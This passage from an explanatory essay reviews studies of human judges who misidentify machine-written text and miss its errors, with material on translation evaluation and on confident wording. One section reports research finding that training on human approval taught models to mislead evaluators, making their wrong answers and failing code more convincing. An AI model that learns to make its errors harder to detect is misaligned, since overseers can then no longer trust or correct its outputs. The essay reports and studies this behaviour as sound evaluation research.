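If a panel is wrong more often than right, the organizer could reverse its answers. For the majority verdict of 101 independent judges who are each right 46.6 percent of the time, this would raise accuracy from 25 percent to 75 percent. With the variation between poems assumed above, accuracy after the reversal would be about 60 percent.

Reversing the judges' answers works only if the organizer knows that the judges are wrong more often than right and can expect that to continue. In Jones and Bergen's conversations, questioners were right 27 percent of the time when GPT-4.5 played a casual young person and 64 percent when it did not. Reversing their answers would change those figures to 73 and 36 percent. For a mixture of the two, reversal helps only if the model plays the character in more than about 38 percent of the conversations. An organizer who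 does not know how people have instructed their models can't know whether reversal would help with a new batch.

The judges can change too. Once they learn that machines use slang, they may stop taking it as a sign of a human writer. An organizer who kept reversing their answers would then make their correct answers wrong.

### Testing the judges

The organizer can measure the judges' accuracy by mixing in texts of known origin without saying which ones they are. The further accuracy is below chance, the fewer answers are needed to detect it. If true accuracy is 27 percent, about 35 answers give an 80 percent chance of a score too low for guessing to explain, using the same 2.5 percent cut-off as before. If true accuracy is 46.6 percent, the same chance requires about 1,700 answers, and they must cover many different texts, since a few unusual ones could otherwise decide the result.

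The judges' confidence is a poor substitute for such a test. In the study by Clark and colleagues, raters who saw GPT-3's texts did no better than chance, but like those who saw GPT-2's texts, they marked about half of their answers "definitely".

The origin of the test texts has to be certain. Gârbacea and colleagues warn that bots may have written some of the Amazon reviews they counted as human. Text published before language models existed avoids this problem, although it may differ from newer writing in ways that help judges identify it. The generated texts should come from models the judges are likely to meet, prompted with the kinds of instructions people use, and the organizer needs to replace these texts as models change.

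Feedback on some of these texts can also teach the judges, as it did in the Czech experiment. To measure what the judges have learned, the organizer then needs new texts, including some from models they did not practice on.

An organizer who knows both pass rates can correct for the judges' errors in a large batch. As before, H is the share of human texts that the judges call human, and M is the share of generated ones. If they call a share s of the new batch human, the estimated share of generated texts in it is

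(H − s)/(H − M).

The formula works even when M is larger than H, so judges who are reliably wrong can still provide a useful estimate. But when the two rates are close, a small change in s changes the estimate a lot. In the poetry study the rates differed by 6.8 percentage points, so a change of one point in s would move the estimate by about 15 points.

Both rates also matter when the verdict concerns one person's work. In the review study, single judges called 54 percent of generated reviews and 21 percent of human ones fake. If one text in ten is generated, only 22 percent of the texts such a judge calls machine-written really are, because there are so many more human texts to misjudge. And if M is larger than H, a "machine" verdict makes it less likely that a machine wrote the text. Overall accuracy on a balanced test doesn't show either of these risks to a student or job applicant.

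### Why "indistinguishable from human" is no longer the top mark

Treating 50 percent accuracy as the best possible result, as the GPT-3 researchers did, makes sense if a model can approach human quality but not exceed it. Once accuracy can fall below 50 percent, closeness to 50 no longer works as a ranking of models. Suppose readers are right 58 percent of the time about one model and 42 percent about another. Both are eight points from 50, but readers find the first model's text less human than text written by people and the second model's text more human.

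Treating lower judge accuracy as better, even below chance, rewards anything that makes a text seem human. GPT-4.5 would score much higher for playing a casual character, although its writing was no better. Quality needs to be measured separately, on a scale that allows machine texts to score higher than the human ones.

In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, Sebo, Nie and Wang (2026) give an example of judges rating machine text above human text. They had GPT-4 write new titles for 50 articles published in leading medical journals in 2000, using only the abstracts. Twenty-one researchers compared each new title with the original without being told that AI was involved, and they preferred GPT-4's in 61.8 percent of 1,049 judgments. The researchers also rated GPT-4's titles as matching the abstracts better, with a score of 7.9 against 6.7 on a ten-point scale.

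A test that only checked whether GPT-4's titles were as good as human ones would have missed this advantage. The comparison somewhat favored GPT-4, because the researchers judged the titles against the abstract, which was all the model had seen, while the original authors had titled the whole study. The ratings also measure how well a title seems to fit, and a title can fit an abstract perfectly even if the study is wrong.

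The human examples that researchers use as a standard can be mediocre. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had people rate summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides by four language models alongside the human versions from the same collections. The human versions came third of five among people who gave only an overall score and last among people who also looked for specific errors. Several of the gaps were tiny, such as 3.50 against 3.51 on a five-point scale, so the order means little, but people clearly did not rate the human writing best.

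### Translators and crowd workers

Ratings without a ceiling still depend on who gives them. The best evidence comes from translation, where a reader who knows both languages can compare each version with the original. Human evaluations at WMT, a yearly competition for translation systems, led to claims that machines had matched or passed human translators. According to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), crowd workers gave about two thirds of the judgments in the 2019 competition, and fewer than half of those judgments came from workers who had passed quality control.

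Earlier research on 11 languages gave reason to doubt crowd workers' judgments of machine translations. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports that crowd workers scored these translations higher than professional translators did and corrected very little. People without training in translation may not notice the subtle differences that make one version better than another.

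In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested this on the 2020 competition, using ten translations of the same news articles from English into German and ten from Chinese into English. Some were by people and the rest by machines. Crowd workers and professional translators rated them separately on the same scale from 0 to 6. Other professionals marked every error they found, up to five per segment (usually a sentence). The penalty was five points for a major error and one for most minor ones.

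The table shows where the human translations ranked among the ten versions. In the original competition, crowd workers rated the translations from Chinese, while researchers and translators rated those from English. The competition did not rate one of the human translations from Chinese, so its ranking for Chinese has nine places.

| Human translation | Original competition | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals marking errors |
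|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| English to German, B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| English to German, paraphrased | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Chinese to English, A | Not rated | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Chinese to English, B | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

Professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, but crowd workers using the same scale ranked a machine first for Chinese and a human translation seventh. The crowd workers' scores for all ten versions lay between 4.83 and 5.11, so they mostly missed large differences. In the original competition, the ranking for Chinese was negatively correlated with the ranking based on marked errors, which is like scoring below chance, but for judging quality.

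The crowd workers in that competition had a harder task because they did not see the Chinese original. They compared each version with another human translation, so they may have marked down good translations that used different words. The comparison on the 0-to-6 scale is fairer, although Freitag and colleagues collected three professional ratings per segment and only one from the crowd.

The marked errors suggest what untrained readers overlook. In the German translations, machines lost about four times as many points as people for mistranslation, but only about twice as many for awkward style or grammar, so a reader who goes mainly by how a translation sounds will miss much of the difference. Untrained raters may also undervalue the paraphrased translation, which linguists deliberately moved away from the original's sentence structure. Freitag and colleagues suggest that these raters prefer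 literal versions because those are easier to check. But the raters who put the paraphrased translation last in the competition included translators, so lack of training can't be the whole explanation.

Marking errors is slow. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a dependable ranking requires about 950 rated segments per system for German and 3,700 for Chinese. Even professionals often disagree about individual segments. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement scores of 0.58 for German and 0.41 for Chinese, although simpler methods did worse. It also describes expert error marking as a common gold standard in WMT's tests of automatic measures.

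Machines have since passed human translators by this stricter standard too. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined how the competition's human translations ranked when annotators marked errors. A human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024, when human versions placed between second and ninth. Annotators found errors in 19 to 87 percent of the human segments, depending on the languages.

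The human versions are ordinary commissioned translations, and better translators might still have won. One human version in 2023 placed twelfth of 16, which probably reflects the quality of that translation more than human ability. Even so, professionals now rank some machine translations above the human versions that evaluators use as a standard. The 2021 finding that untrained judges had ranked machines too high too early did not guarantee that human translators would stay ahead.

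Replacing the judges with software brings other problems. Many automatic measures compare a machine's translation with a human one, so they depend on the human version being right. Kim and colleagues replaced names in human translations with other names and found that none of five such measures reliably detected the errors. The replacements altered the order in up to eight of 36 comparisons between translation systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gives an automatic ranking of the 2025 competition, but states that the official ranking will use human evaluation because it is more reliable.

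### Real errors and false alarms

Crowd workers may do better when they have to point to specific faults. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) developed Scarecrow, a method for this. Workers took a paid training course and had to score at least 90 out of 100. They then read news paragraphs without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They marked each faulty passage, chose one of ten types of fault, such as repetition or self-contradiction, and explained what was wrong.

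Ten workers read each paragraph, because any one of them missed most of what the others found. For self-contradictions, a single worker marked only 9 percent of the words that at least one of the other nine had marked. A majority vote would combine these answers badly, because most workers overlook most errors and would outvote a worker who noticed one.

With the best settings, GPT-3's paragraphs received about as few error marks as human ones. One of the researchers then checked 160 of the marks, ten of each of eight types for each source. After adjusting for how common each type was, Dou and colleagues estimated that 48 percent of the faults marked in GPT-3's text were real, compared with 9 percent in the human text. Since the totals were similar, the workers had found about five times as many real faults in GPT-3's text. The raw counts didn't show this difference because more of the marks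 on the human text were false alarms.

The estimate is rough because it depends on one careful reader and 80 marks for each source, and it leaves out faults that nobody marked. But it illustrates a general problem. As text improves and real errors become rare, false alarms make up more of what judges report, so a simple count of reports becomes a poorer measure of quality.

Human paragraphs also had the most marks for technical terms and for claims a reader would have to look up. Dou and colleagues did not count these as errors, since news reports contain many specific names and figures. A judge who counted them as errors would penalize detailed reporting and favor vague text, much as some poetry readers mistook difficult lines for a machine's nonsense.

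### Confident wording

Style can also hide errors. Hosking and colleagues instructed language models to answer either cautiously or assertively and compared the factual errors that crowd workers found with those that the researchers found in a sample of the same answers. They left out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowd workers found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
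|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers judged the assertive answers the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, while the researchers found the reverse. If the researchers were right, the workers caught at most about one in 11 of the faulty assertive answers, compared with just over half of the faulty cautious ones. Anyone using the crowd's figures to choose the most accurate style would have chosen the least accurate one.

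The researchers knew what they were testing and say their own judgments were not strictly unbiased. Cautious answers were also shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Neither point explains why the crowd found fewer errors in assertive text when the researchers found more. The researchers told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google but paid them only 60 pence to check a pair of answers for every type of error, so many workers probably relied on their impressions.

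In another part of the study, workers' general impressions affected how they judged specific faults. Some workers saw an answer that the model had written to a different request. The mismatch should not affect whether the answer's facts are true, yet workers reported more factual errors in such answers. They seem to have decided that the answer was bad and assumed that its facts were wrong too. In the same way, judges could report too few factual errors in a well-written answer.

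### Training on approval

This matters for preference training as well as testing. If people approve of confident mistakes, a model trained on their approval may learn to make its mistakes more convincing. Hosking and colleagues found that people rated assertive answers higher in quality, and saw early signs that preference training makes models more assertive.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with rewards designed to imitate human approval, without instructing them to mislead anyone. Evaluators then had a few minutes to decide whether the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. After the training, evaluators approved more answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. Evaluators made more mistakes in all three versions of the experiment, and in one version with two-choice reading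 questions, their accuracy fell from above chance to below it.

That resembles below-chance detection of authorship, but such a test need not have equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If a model is wrong more than half the time, someone who approves of everything will be too. Wen and colleagues made a better comparison by looking only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators accepted these wrong answers much more often after training, so the training had made errors harder to catch. The models were small by current standards and the evaluators had little time, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

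*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after training on feedback, a model received higher satisfaction ratings but also used more misleading language, including more unverified claims. This fits the concern that higher approval does not always mean greater accuracy, though it does not show how many of the misleading statements an evaluator would catch.

### Checking work without knowing who wrote it

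Scoring below chance at detecting machine text is no reason to stop using people to find errors in it, because they can check a text without knowing who wrote it. A mathematician who wrongly believes that a colleague wrote a proof can still find a step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and an accountant can add up the figures in a report whoever its author is.

Software can remove the influence of style altogether. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows formal rules, so elegant or confident wording has no effect. Likewise, the result of testing a program depends on what the program does when it runs. Both checks also avoid the problem of voting among misled judges.

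People still decide what the software checks. A proof checker can confirm that a formal statement is true, but someone has to make sure it means what the mathematician intended. Tests can also miss errors. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators could write and run their own tests, but they usually wrote only two or three simple ones. They made more mistakes after the model was trained, partly because its incorrect programs could pass those tests. Better tests would have caught more of the errors without anyone needing to know which model wrote the program.

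Many texts have no such check. A news analysis, a medical summary or a legal argument contains some facts that a reader can look up and some judgments that no program can verify. For these, the studies of translation and confident wording support using judges who know the subject, have time to consult sources and must point to each error. Clark and colleagues also recommend testing whether generated text is useful for its purpose instead of whether it seems human. For instructions, that could mean asking people to follow them and seeing whether they succeed.

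### Is it the same failure?

The studies of authorship and the studies of errors both found that smooth or confident writing can mislead readers. But they mostly used different people, texts and models, so they don't show whether the people who mistake machine text for human writing are also the ones who miss its errors.

To test whether the two failures share a cause, researchers could ask the same people to judge whether texts were machine-written and to find errors planted in them. Each text would have four versions, either correct or incorrect and either confident or cautious. Each reader would see only one version of a text, so that nobody could spot an error by comparing versions. If confidence makes readers more likely both to call generated text human and to overlook its errors, the two failures have at least one cause in common. If it only makes them more likely to overlook errors,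 the failures are probably separate.

Researchers could also check whether people who do badly at one task also do badly at the other, but this needs a fairly long test. Suppose the true correlation between the two abilities is 0.5 and people's true accuracy varies by 7 points on each task. With 23 answers per task, luck would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.16, and the study would need about 325 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With 200 answers per task, about 50 people would be enough.

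A correlation between recognizing machine text and finding factual errors could still come from general ability, since people who reason well may do better at both. A stronger test would use feedback to train some people to recognize machine text and others to find factual errors. If learning to recognize machine text also helped people catch errors in new texts without feedback, general ability alone would not explain the link. If each group improved only at what it had practiced, organizations would have to test and train their judges separately for each task.
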